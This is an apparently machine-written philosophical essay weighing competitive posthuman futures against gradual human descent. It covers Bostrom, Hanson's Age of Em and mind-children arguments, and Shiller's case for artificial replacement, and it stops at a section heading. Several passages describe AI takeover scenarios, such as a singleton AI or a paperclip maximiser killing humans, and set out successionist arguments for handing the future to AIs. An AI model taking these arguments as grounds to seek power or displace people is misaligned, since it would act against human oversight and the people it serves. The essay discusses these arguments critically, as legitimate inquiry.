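# Would a posthuman future shaped by competition be acceptable, compared with our own descendants becoming posthuman?

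## The futures being compared

A posthuman future is one in which beings with capacities far beyond those of present humans hold the position in the world that humanity holds now. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a future would be acceptable, and much of the disagreement is about how the posthumans come to be there. Many people can accept a future in which our descendants, a few million years from now, resemble us as little as we resemble the early primates. Many of the same people recoil from a future in which artificial minds, or humans who have re-engineered themselves, outcompete everyone else and settle the galaxy. The difference cannot simply be that some lose out, because both futures involve competition and both end with no one like us. Natural evolution works through some lineages leaving more offspring than others, and the Neanderthals, who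 once shared Europe with our ancestors, left no separate line.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (memory, reasoning and attention, and the ability to appreciate music or humour) and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). His example is someone who celebrates a 170th birthday feeling stronger than ever.

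A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman, whatever its ancestry. An altered human, a software copy of a brain and an artificial mind can all qualify. Arguably, a machine that reasons far better than any human but feels nothing at all can too. Calling a being posthuman therefore doesn't imply that its life is worth living. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, while others would be wretched, as some human lives are.

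A *descendant* inherits traits from us, while a *successor* comes to hold the power that humanity now holds. Our great-grandchildren will probably be both. People dispute whether an AI that learned from human writing counts as a descendant, so "biological descendant" is clearer when that is what one means.

*Selection* is the process by which kinds of agent that survive better, or that grow or copy themselves faster, become more common. For example, bacteria that withstand an antibiotic make up most of the next generation. Selection can also act on things without genes, so a company that reinvests all its profits may crowd out one that spends some of them on its staff. Where selection favours fast breeding and nothing checks it, the result may be a *Malthusian condition*, in which population grows until each member has only what it needs to survive and reproduce. A village in this condition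 that doubles its harvest grows until each family eats no better than before.

*Value drift* is change in a population's values that its earlier members did not choose and might not endorse. The Puritans who founded Boston in 1630 would not have picked the values of Bostonians today. Under *value lock-in*, one set of values stays fixed for a very long time, as if those Puritans had built machines that enforced their creed for a million years. Lock-in is easiest to imagine under a *singleton*, a world order with a single top decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own rule, such as a world government with no rival army. An *emulation* is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. An emulation of a tax lawyer would remember her clients and her childhood.

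### Five routes to a posthuman world

Most people who say that change does not trouble them seem to have slow natural evolution in mind. In this future, family lines within one species compete. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, dates our first human-like ancestors, *Homo habilis*, to about 2 million years ago, or about 80,000 generations at 25 years each. Each generation raises the next and dies of ordinary causes, and nobody notices much change in their lifetime.

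One difficulty with using this route as the standard of comparison is that there may not be enough time for it to happen. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, in the last half of one per cent of those 2 million years, and everything from writing to computers has come since. Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely technological civilisation is to stay within the range we would recognise as human. This route may therefore be the least likely of the five futures, although it is the one people find easiest to accept.

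With deliberate enhancement over generations, people choose changes instead of leaving them to chance mutation. They compete for jobs, status and advantages for their children. The change takes decades or centuries, and existing humans can take part. In Bostrom's story, a person first loses a pain in the knee and starts to think more clearly, then takes up the saxophone, and a century later is inventing art forms in a language that grew out of English. People who decline the treatments survive, but their grandchildren may fall behind their classmates.

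Some people expect enhancement to end in a merger with AI, so that no one gets left behind. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts this in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), citing chess as evidence. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but after that the human added nothing. If that pattern holds elsewhere, merged beings would have a short advantage and then lose to pure machines. Chess is a narrow game with a fixed goal, so the inference is far from secure, but it suggests that a merger would need protection from competition to last.

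Competing emulations would bring change at a different speed. Bostrom describes how an emulation would be made, a procedure he calls uploading. Technicians feed preserved brain tissue into an array of microscopes that slice and scan it. Software then reconstructs the three-dimensional network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer runs the whole structure, and if all goes well, the original mind now exists as software, including its memory and personality. It can live in a robot body or in virtual reality.

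This future would be competitive because emulations could copy themselves. Copying might take as long as copying a large piece of software, perhaps minutes or hours, and each copy would immediately have all the skills of the original. With enough hardware, one emulation that doubled every hour would outnumber the present human population in 33 hours. Because hardware would be limited, copies would compete for computing power, with a Malthusian condition as one possible result. Better algorithms might also let emulations think thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. At a thousandfold speed-up, they would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Biological humans could hardly compete with them for work, and would depend on what they owned and on whether the emulations continued to respect their ownership.

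With many competing AIs, the link to particular human minds disappears as well. AI systems compete with one another, as do the firms and states that deploy them. The pace of this change is uncertain. Smarter machines can design still smarter ones, but Bostrom points out that the easiest improvements come first, and that growth explodes only if intelligence rises faster than the difficulty of the next step. The fate of existing humans is equally uncertain. In Alexander's hopeful version in Astral Codex Ten, humans and AIs live together peacefully for a while, some of them merge, and the AIs and cyborgs leave to colonise the galaxy. These AIs and cyborgs have political squabbles, monuments and art we could not understand. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out without violence.

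In this future, one AI ends the competition early by improving so quickly that no rival catches up. It becomes a singleton, possibly within a very short time, and what happens next depends on its goals. In Alexander's pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, kills all humans and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art and does only the science it needs to make paperclips. A dominant AI with kinder goals might protect humans for as long as it lasted. People use "AI taking over" to describe both this route and the previous one, although they work in nearly opposite ways. Selection among many competing AIs may lead to values that no one chose, whereas under a single AI selection has more or less stopped, and that AI's values may stay fixed whether or not they are good.

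### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that a posthuman future would be terrible may mean that the outcome would be bad, that getting there would wrong somebody, or that we have no right to bring it about. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks nearly everyone would say we should stop them if we can. He denies that this is bigotry, since nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people, and he rests the answer on basic rights to life, liberty and property. Killing us could still be a crime even if it led to a good outcome, such as a galaxy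 full of flourishing aliens. But this is an objection only to replacement by force. Alexander seems to recognise this, because he goes on to say that he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force.

A future can also be a disaster without wronging anyone. For example, humans might die out because they come to prefer robots to one another, a possibility Alexander mentions in passing. This need not violate anyone's rights, but if the remaining machines have no inner experience, the universe may contain nothing of value from then on.

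Whether anyone has the right to make people posthuman is a separate question from whether the change harms them. A company that painlessly made every future child posthuman would be deciding for eight billion people who never gave it that job, even if the children were glad of it and their parents were no worse off. Nobody directs natural evolution, so nobody asks whether it had the right to change us, and this may be partly why it seems so innocent.

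Bostrom sorts objections to posthumanity along partly similar lines. Critics may hold that it is impossible, that it would be too costly or risky, that it would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that it would be bad for us to become or create posthumans even if their lives were at least as good as ours. He answers only the last two objections and sets aside the rest, including concerns about conflict between humans and posthumans. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still reject every competitive route to the world he describes.

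### From Butler to Larry Page

The worry goes back at least to 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving, with humans as their breeders, and that we were making successors to whom we would eventually be what horses and dogs are to us. Butler thought the machines would probably treat us well, but he ended by calling for war to the death against them. H. G. Wells imagined biological successors in *The Time Machine* (1895). By the year 802,701, humanity has split into the Eloi, pretty and incurious creatures who live above ground, and the Morlocks, who tend the machinery below and eat the Eloi. Both descend from us through slow evolution. Readers have generally found this future horrible, which is a reason to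 doubt that descent and gradual change are enough to make a posthuman future acceptable.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to outcompete humans and thought we should regard them as our offspring, who would carry on our culture after us. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of today's techno-utopian dream.

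The best-known clash over the question was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, at a birthday party for Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with two of the guests, places it in Napa Valley in July 2015, when Musk turned 44. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case we were doomed. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at his 2013 party instead.

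Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of that insult. In testimony quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he added that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. That answer rests on the word of Musk, who was a litigant at the time and lost the case. Page's remark about the best winning has better support, and it is more useful because it equates winning a contest for resources with being better, when something can win without being better.

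### Five positions

The economist Robin Hanson, who applies Moravec's phrase "mind children" to AIs, thinks we should be ready to accept whatever our descendants become. Successionists hold that humanity may, or should, hand the future to better artificial beings. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, quoted in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, has said that "we should not resist succession". Others, like Bostrom in his scenarios of future evolution, fear that unchecked competition could eliminate what we value and leave only agents that are good at competing. Some people would accept posthumans of any origin, provided they keep what matters, such as consciousness, love or curiosity. Others believe that humans may side with humanity because it is their own, even against successors who are in no way worse.

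## The case for accepting whatever our descendants become

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. He expects our descendants to become very strange with or without AI, and he doesn't claim that we would like them. But he argues that people who would let their great-grandchildren grow strange have no good reason to fight artificial successors for doing the same.

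### Conflict between generations

Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's paper on the risks of AI. They had warned that machines might surpass us in manufacturing, science, charm and strategy, leaving us with nothing to offer in a negotiation. The machines might then incidentally destroy what we value unless someone programmed them to preserve it. In his reply, reprinted in full in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson repeats this warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI". The warning still makes sense, and he concludes that it isn't specific to AI.

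Hanson starts from three long-run trends. Humanity's total power and capacity have grown. That growth has sped up, mostly in the big transitions from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. Our values have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster. Lifespans have held steady or lengthened, so a single lifetime takes in more change than it used to. A farmer in 1200 could expect her grandchildren to work and worship much as she did, whereas a woman born in 1930 may have grandchildren who disagree with her about sex, God and the nation. If the trends continue, the old will share the world with younger generations who are far more powerful and want quite different things. He says it hardly matters whether the young are machines or "biological meat".

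Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to go much further, by slowing progress until someone learns how to build AIs with clearly specified goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism" and doubts it could work.

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made human-level AI seem much closer, he restated the argument with three assumptions: human cultures are highly plastic; over the last 100,000 years, they have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change; and those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now. Our descendants would then soon have values very unlike ours, perhaps within our lifetimes. In AI safety terms, they would be "unaligned", meaning that their goals would not match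 what their makers wanted. On this view, anyone who fears unaligned AI should fear their own descendants for the same reason.

Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly improved itself and seized control would be worse in one respect, because it would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. But he also admits that older minds may not get to retire in peace even if their successors are human. His argument is therefore less reassuring than it first sounds, since it makes the two futures seem more alike partly by making the human one look worse. A reader who accepts every step could reasonably be alarmed about both.

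Commenters on the reprinted reply objected that human generations have disagreed about which god to believe in or which enemies to kill, but have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their elders. They argued that an AI that wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware would disagree with us in a different way. Hanson responds by asking how anyone knows that human values will stay within bounds when cultures have varied so much.

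In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson debated this with critics. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people change their minds about means while their core values, such as enjoying their experiences, stay the same. Hanson replied that we can't tell which of our goals are basic, such as whether we want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. He also asked how general a value has to be before we insist that it survive. A person who loves a song may not mind losing it if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if something equally complex and skilful replaces it. Hanson sees no principle for stopping at any particular point, but Grace could be unsure where she would stop and still be sure that she would reject a world in which nothing happens except that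 a number in a ledger gets bigger.

### AIs as heirs

Even if human and artificial successors would be equally strange, that isn't a reason to welcome either. Hanson offers a reason in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, where he argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He counts as a person's "genes" anything in her that codes for her behaviour and that of her descendants. DNA once held nearly all of these, but he thinks culture has held most of them in humans for at least ten thousand years. A child gets her language, manners and views on marriage from the people around her. Developers who want AIs to share our world are now giving them cultural traits too, among which Hanson lists awe, laughter, love, markets, law and democracy. AIs will therefore carry our genes, in his broad sense, and will tend to pass them on when they help to build better AIs.

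Natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants who differ greatly from them. So Hanson says that an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

This argument depends on whether AIs actually inherit these traits. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson expects commerce to make this happen, because customers want products that act as if they shared the customers' values. He compares building such products to raising children, whom adults press to behave well until the behaviour becomes their own. Grace pointed out that ChatGPT could only pretend, briefly, to care about Star Trek versus Star Wars. Hanson answered that its descendants would care, and would carry on our argument about Plato and Aristotle with real feeling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, told him that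 nobody knows how to make AIs inherit such traits.

The comparison with children is too weak to support Hanson's argument. Children who learn manners under pressure already have human brains, which dispose them to want approval and feel shame. An AI under the same pressure might learn to behave the same way without acquiring any of the underlying motives or feelings.

Hanson illustrates the supposed mistake with an argument against letting anyone leave Earth. Earth people now dominate space people, the argument goes, but space is much bigger, so if anyone leaves, space people will dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. But there are no space people yet. Every family line is on Earth, and any of them could have branches that leave, so keeping everyone at home doesn't protect one line against another. Hanson applies the same reasoning to minds. In his view, human minds are one kind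 among a vast range of possible minds, and AIs are the descendants who will spread into the rest of that range.

In a conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson extended this into a theory of which loyalties make evolutionary sense. He calls a faction "fertile" if promoting it spreads one's own genes or culture, as promoting one's family or home region does. Siding with one's own generation against all later ones is infertile, because a generation can leave a legacy only through later ones. Hanson thinks siding with humans against AIs is also infertile, and he suspects that people who do so are "othering" the AIs. Joe Carlsmith discusses this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*

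Hanson weakens the space analogy by allowing that hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less well suited to space. Many people could object to AI on similar grounds. If AIs inherit mainly from English-language websites and the preferences of a few Californian companies, a Quechua-speaking farmer in Peru has little stake in their success.

Hanson's essay *On Evolved Values* sets a stricter test. If your actions spread the use of the colour purple, you may still be losing the evolutionary game, because purple is only one part of the package of traits that leads you to promote it. If the rest of the package reproduces less than its rivals, purple will eventually decline too. By this test, even if AIs keep our jokes and contract law, these may eventually decline if human families dwindle. Hanson could reply that AIs don't need human families to reproduce,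 so they can carry the jokes on instead. But then the jokes will last only if they help AIs compete. Hanson thinks that laughter, love and law exist for functional reasons and will survive in some form, but this doesn't assure us that we would recognise that form.

### Expanding or staying home

Hanson also thinks that we would lose far more by refusing change than people realise. In blog posts collected in *Our Future*, he calls a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes what it touches and prevents other grabby civilisations from arising in the space it controls. He estimates that there is about one per million galaxies and that each spreads at about half the speed of light. If we became grabby, we would meet the others in roughly a billion years. There may be many more "quiet" civilisations, which don't expand, but Hanson thinks they rarely do much or last long. In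 *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the general picture plausible and says that a technological civilisation has 10 million years or so before its course is set.

A quiet humanity might leave records on the Moon or Mars that grabby aliens could one day study for clues about how other aliens behave. Hanson asks readers whether they find this legacy exciting, and clearly expects them to say no.

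This bears on AI because staying quiet would require worldwide agreement to avoid technologies that might have strange results. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that we have already made one such choice about nuclear energy, and that we could otherwise be using ten times as much energy. Once colonists leave for another star, no one can enforce the same rules on everyone. Our descendants could then fill the nearest million galaxies, and they would be very weird by our standards. Hanson prefers this to a civilisation that controls its descendants, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays.

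Grace asked about a possible third option, delaying for a while to gain more control over future values. Hanson doubted that this would make a difference in the long run. He suggested that if the engineers of 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building any, they would probably have learned little. He is right that people often learn by building things. Still, the computers of 1960 couldn't take decisions away from their designers, and a twenty-year delay is tiny compared with the billion years Hanson is considering.

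Filling a million galaxies is also an improvement only if what fills them is worth having. Hanson doesn't quite deny this. When Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to get before he wished that no one had built AI, Hanson said he would have to prefer a future in which humanity lived some number of further years and then went extinct. He found such judgements hard to make, but said that vast uniformity would disappoint him and that he hoped for something complex and interesting. So even Hanson would regret some futures, though he asks less of the future than his critics do and trusts competition to provide it.

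### The age of em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes one competitive future in great detail. He assumes that brain emulations, which he calls ems, become cheap, that markets stay competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much. He uses standard economics, physics and social science to predict what sort of society would result.

Wages fall because workers are easy to copy. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $2 an hour to rent and the em's work is worth $20 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit, so people keep adding copies until the wage falls close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson thinks this would happen by the time about a thousand scanned humans were competing for jobs and there were a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Almost all wages would then be at most about four times the cost of running an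 em, or about $8 an hour in this example. Strong global limits on copying could prevent this, but enforcing them would take heavy surveillance. Hanson points out that most humans before industry, and nearly all animals, have lived near subsistence. Poor ems at least need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime.

Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it, and spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual worlds. Most wages go to copies of the thousand or so most productive humans. Each set of copies forms a clan known by a single name, such as John. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and retires or ends by the end of it, and many of its tasks take only an hour. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a part of their life they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Within a few subjective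 centuries, longer-lived ems become too inflexible to compete and retire to run at slow speeds, which costs very little. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar.

Biological humans can't earn wages in this world. Their share of wealth shrinks, but total wealth grows so fast that those who own assets become rich. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. He relies more on law than on shared values to protect them. In conversations paraphrased by Lantz, he says someone moving abroad should ask whether the country has stable laws and respects property, but need not ask whether its people share her values. Aaronson replied with the case of a Jewish family deciding whether to return to Europe in the 1930s. The laws might have looked acceptable, but the family would have been wise to consider the culture too,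 because culture can change the laws. This is a serious problem for the humans in Hanson's scenario, because the ems around them could go through decades of politics in a few weeks.

Hanson judges the em world favourably. He thinks ems would be warm and moral by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, and that very many of them would find their lives worth living. He asks readers to try hard to see this world as its residents would before disowning them.

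The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), doubts that the residents would be as Hanson describes them. He suspects that employers who copied only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson expects the most productive people to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable, so he predicts a livelier society from the same selection. If Caplan is right, there is less in an em's life for us to recognise and admire. Yet he considers the scenario very bright for biological humans, and says Hanson scares readers needlessly by telling them they will be "sidelined".

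How far ems' wages exceed subsistence matters too. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also called *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson seems to hint that ems would earn 50 per cent more than subsistence rather than 1 per cent more. An em could then spend a third of its income on things it doesn't need for survival, whereas at 1 per cent it would have almost nothing to spare for a friend or a hobby.

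Hanson says that to most ems it seems good to be an em, but selection weakens this as evidence that their lives are good. Ems that dreaded ending after an hour's work would rarely be copied, so nearly all existing ems would be content, whatever their lives were like. Hanson could fairly answer that selection also shaped our own contentment, and we don't dismiss it for that reason.

Ems are also the easiest artificial successors to accept. Hanson thinks they would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity, though they might be less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. He assumed that other AI software would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. That now looks unlikely, because language models have since improved much faster than brain emulation. A reader could therefore like the world Hanson describes and still have no view about successors that aren't copied from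 human brains.

### Maladaptive culture

Hanson has more recently come to worry about the culture we already have. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) says that cultural evolution drives our rapid changes in cultural norms and that reason contributes little. He no longer trusts that process to produce norms that work. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he reasons that competition between cultures used to matter more than change within them, but that there are now far fewer cultures, and less famine and war to eliminate the ones with bad habits. Norms keep changing anyway, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson blames activism and the status games of elites. He treats falling birth rates as the main symptom. He predicts that population will fall and that innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and that over the following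 centuries the future will pass to the descendants of insular groups that have many children.

In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella interviews Hanson about what would make an artificial successor worthy of taking over from us, and Hanson says it must be able to adapt. He expects our present order to collapse and something more adaptive to replace it unless we change course radically. He has also said that he would be a little more optimistic if human-level AI or ems arrived before the collapse. If he is right, humanity can't keep things as they are by turning down AI, and the real alternative to artificial successors might be a long decline.

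Hanson has spent years telling other people not to mind if values change, yet drift bothers him. The most consistent reading is that he accepts changes that have survived selection and distrusts those that selection has hardly tested. But by that standard the insular groups succeed, because they last. If Hanson regrets a future without innovation, it must be because he wants a large and inventive civilisation for its own sake. He is then insisting on certain values, as Grace did when she rejected the world of the growing ledger, though they disagree about which values to insist on.

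### From evolution to ethics

Aaronson put the most basic objection to Hanson. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which loyalties we should have. A man who could father a thousand children through sperm banks and declines is making an evolutionary mistake, but hardly anyone thinks he is doing wrong. Hanson immediately replied that an evolutionary reason could be a moral reason, but this assumes what Aaronson was disputing.

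He gave Mowshowitz a better argument. We know so little about what we really want that a theory that predicts our loyalties is helpful. Evolutionary theory predicts that we will favour our families, and we do, so we have some reason to endorse that loyalty. It gives no similar support to favouring humans over AIs, so perhaps we should embrace that loyalty less. This is a reasonable way to treat a feeling one already doubts, but it has much less force against someone who has thought about the matter and still cares whether there are humans.

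In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson concedes that people may not care about winning the evolutionary game, but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. Someone who builds a useful bridge when doing so harms her own lineage leaves behind a future with fewer people inclined to build bridges. This is his strongest reply, because it appeals to her own values and doesn't require her to care about evolution for its own sake. However, he also predicts that with enough further selection our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants, and he calls this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. If the bridge-builder's heirs build bridges only when it adds to their own numbers, her lineage will have survived without her public spirit. Hanson sees no way to avoid this except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks that would take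 a strong civilisation-wide government and risk a slow rot, and he doesn't think it would be worth it.

The case may also rely too heavily on the word "descendant." *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* points out that we can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our child without being obliged to treat it like one. Anyone making the case has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the respects that matter. Hanson's best answer is the inheritance argument. A bomb has no outlook for our culture to shape, and a virus carries on nothing of its author's way of life, while an AI trained on human writing at least picks up our languages and arguments. That is a good reason to treat AIs differently from bombs. But if inheritance creates the duty, an AI that has inherited only our vocabulary has a much weaker claim on us than one that has inherited our capacity for love.

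Hanson also thinks it unfair to deny our descendants the freedom to choose what they become, since we want that freedom ourselves. The same post replies that we are still deciding which AIs to build. A developer who builds a friendly AI instead of an unfriendly one hasn't overruled the unfriendly one, because it never existed. She would also have shaped its character just as much if she had built it. Hanson himself says it makes no sense to take sides against space people before there are any. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see how we could be unfair to an AI that no one has built.

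## The case for handing over to better beings

Hanson's argument depends on AIs being our heirs. Other writers would accept successors with no connection to us, provided their lives were better than ours. They would think a galaxy of happy, wise machines worth having even if none had heard of Shakespeare, but not a galaxy of our own miserable descendants. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) thinks the only morally compelling answer to that question is that posthumanity would be better than present humanity, though he then questions that answer.

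### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller begins *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* with what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice on our part, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be.

The last clause is there because of the non-identity problem. Suppose a government burns cheap coal for fifty years. The policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two the people alive are not the ones who would have existed under a cleaner policy. They inherit a hotter planet, but they can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Still, hardly anyone concludes that the coal was harmless. Most of us think it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves by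 imposing great burdens on whoever comes later, which Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.

Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this rule against harm should also accept a reason to benefit. We usually distinguish harming from failing to benefit by asking whether we made a particular person worse off. We can't ask that about the far future, where we are choosing between different possible groups with different levels of well-being. A rule against choosing the lower level is then hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing the higher one. Shiller adds that most policies with long-run effects do some harm, so we could hardly do anything if benefits counted for nothing. But this second argument shows only that benefits can make up for harms. Someone could accept that and still think it is enough to leave a decent human world behind us.

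Next, Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such beings could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and find theorems beautiful. He also assumes that we could leave out our worst traits fairly easily, since a designer with aims other than survival needn't copy what evolution produced. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, which is why we ache as we age, want things we can't have and treat outsiders cruelly.

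Finally, the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive are limited, and could instead support artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller concludes that once we can make such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and use those resources for them.

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone, and nobody would have to commit suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, either all within a generation or gradually, with each human generation much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have one another and their artificial children for company. Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether we would do wrong by refusing to step aside. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species.

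With these safeguards, humanity might never end. If one community in a thousand kept having large families, its descendants could eventually fill the space that everyone else had given up. Shiller suggests we might keep a token human population for the sake of diversity. But keeping it small seems to require limiting people's right to have children, and he wants to respect that right.

Shiller favors creating new beings over improving humans. He thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Some may object that struggle and failure give human life its depth. He grants that some obstacles make a life better, but thinks evolution is very unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of misery. If a being benefits from some chance of failure, its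 designers can include that chance.

The weakest premise may be that people alive today would lose little. Many people would count the end of humanity as a heavy loss to themselves, even if it came painlessly after their deaths. A woman who has spent her life restoring a forest for her great-grandchildren, for example, would lose much of the point of her work. Shiller compares our attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Whether this attachment is a bias is a separate dispute, but a loss isn't small merely because it comes from an attachment.

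### Ten billion lives

Suppose Earth can support ten billion people, and consider a single future generation. In one future, ten billion humans each live at welfare 5. In the other, ten billion artificial beings each live at welfare 9. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

According to the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better if it has a greater sum of welfare, counting everyone who ever lives equally. The humans' total welfare is 50 billion and the artificial beings' is 90 billion, so replacement is better by 40 billion. If replacement also made each of the eight billion people alive today worse off by 0.1, that would subtract only 0.8 billion.

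*Person-affecting* views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On the strictest version, replacement neither harms nor benefits anyone in the future generation, because nobody in it exists in both futures, and artificial beings who are never built or humans who are never conceived lose nothing. Replacement affects only the people alive today, so their loss of 0.1 each is enough to make it worse.

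But the same reasoning would excuse the coal policy, and Shiller describes the view that we owe future generations little as extreme and rarely held. Some philosophers prefer a wider version, on which giving someone a good life benefits them even if they would otherwise never have existed. On this version, each artificial being receives a benefit of 9 and each human a benefit of 5, so replacement is again the better choice. Many people also think that it is wrong to create miserable lives but that we have no duty to create happy ones. They could be indifferent between a generation at 5 and one at 9 and still object strongly to one at minus 3.

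The total view also faces a problem with beings very unlike us. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some entity's life could be worth more than ours, just as ours is worth more than a frog's. One way would be for the entity to have far more of something we already value, such as pleasure. If a single machine could reach a welfare of 100 billion, then on the total view a universe containing only that machine would be better than one containing ten billion flourishing artificial beings. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that we should compare the first two futures by adding up welfare, even if replacement looked attractive there.

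### Settling the universe

The numbers change greatly if the successors leave Earth. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that "trillions of years lie ahead of us", but points out that we can't reach other galaxies while our bodies need oxygen, water and food. Machines would not have this problem. The table below shows a case where machines settle a million planets, with ten billion inhabitants each, while humans stay on one. It also includes two worse futures in which the settlers have poor lives.

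| Future | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | 10 billion | 5 | 50 billion |
| Artificial beings on Earth | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion |
| Flourishing settlers | 10 million billion | 9 | 90 million billion |
| Settlers with lives barely worth living | 10 million billion | 1 | 10 million billion |
| Settlers with lives not worth living | 10 million billion | −1 | −10 million billion |

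On the total view, the flourishing settlers' future is 1.8 million times as good as the human one. Even a 1 per cent chance of it, with a 99 per cent chance of nothing of value, would be worth 18,000 times as much as the certainty of a human future on Earth. Almost any loss to people alive today looks trivial by comparison.

The argument from scale works only for the total view and similar views, such as the wider person-affecting view if one adds up the benefits of being created. If average welfare is what matters, the settlers' average is 9 whether they have one planet or a million. On the strict person-affecting view, the extra planets add nothing, because nobody is worse off if they stay empty. If replacing humanity by force would violate people's rights, it would do so however many planets the victors later settled.

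Even on the total view, scale is a poor argument for ending humanity. Shiller's reasoning depends on humans and artificial beings needing the same limited resources, which is plausible on one planet. With a million planets, leaving Earth to ten billion humans would reduce total welfare by 40 billion units out of 90 million billion, or about one part in two million. A total utilitarian would therefore have a reason to want artificial beings to settle other planets, but hardly any reason to give them Earth.

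It also makes mistakes enormously harmful. If the settlers' lives are slightly worse than never existing, the result is far worse than any catastrophe that could happen on Earth. A total utilitarian should therefore care much more about what the settlers are like than about how soon they leave.

### Successors as insurance

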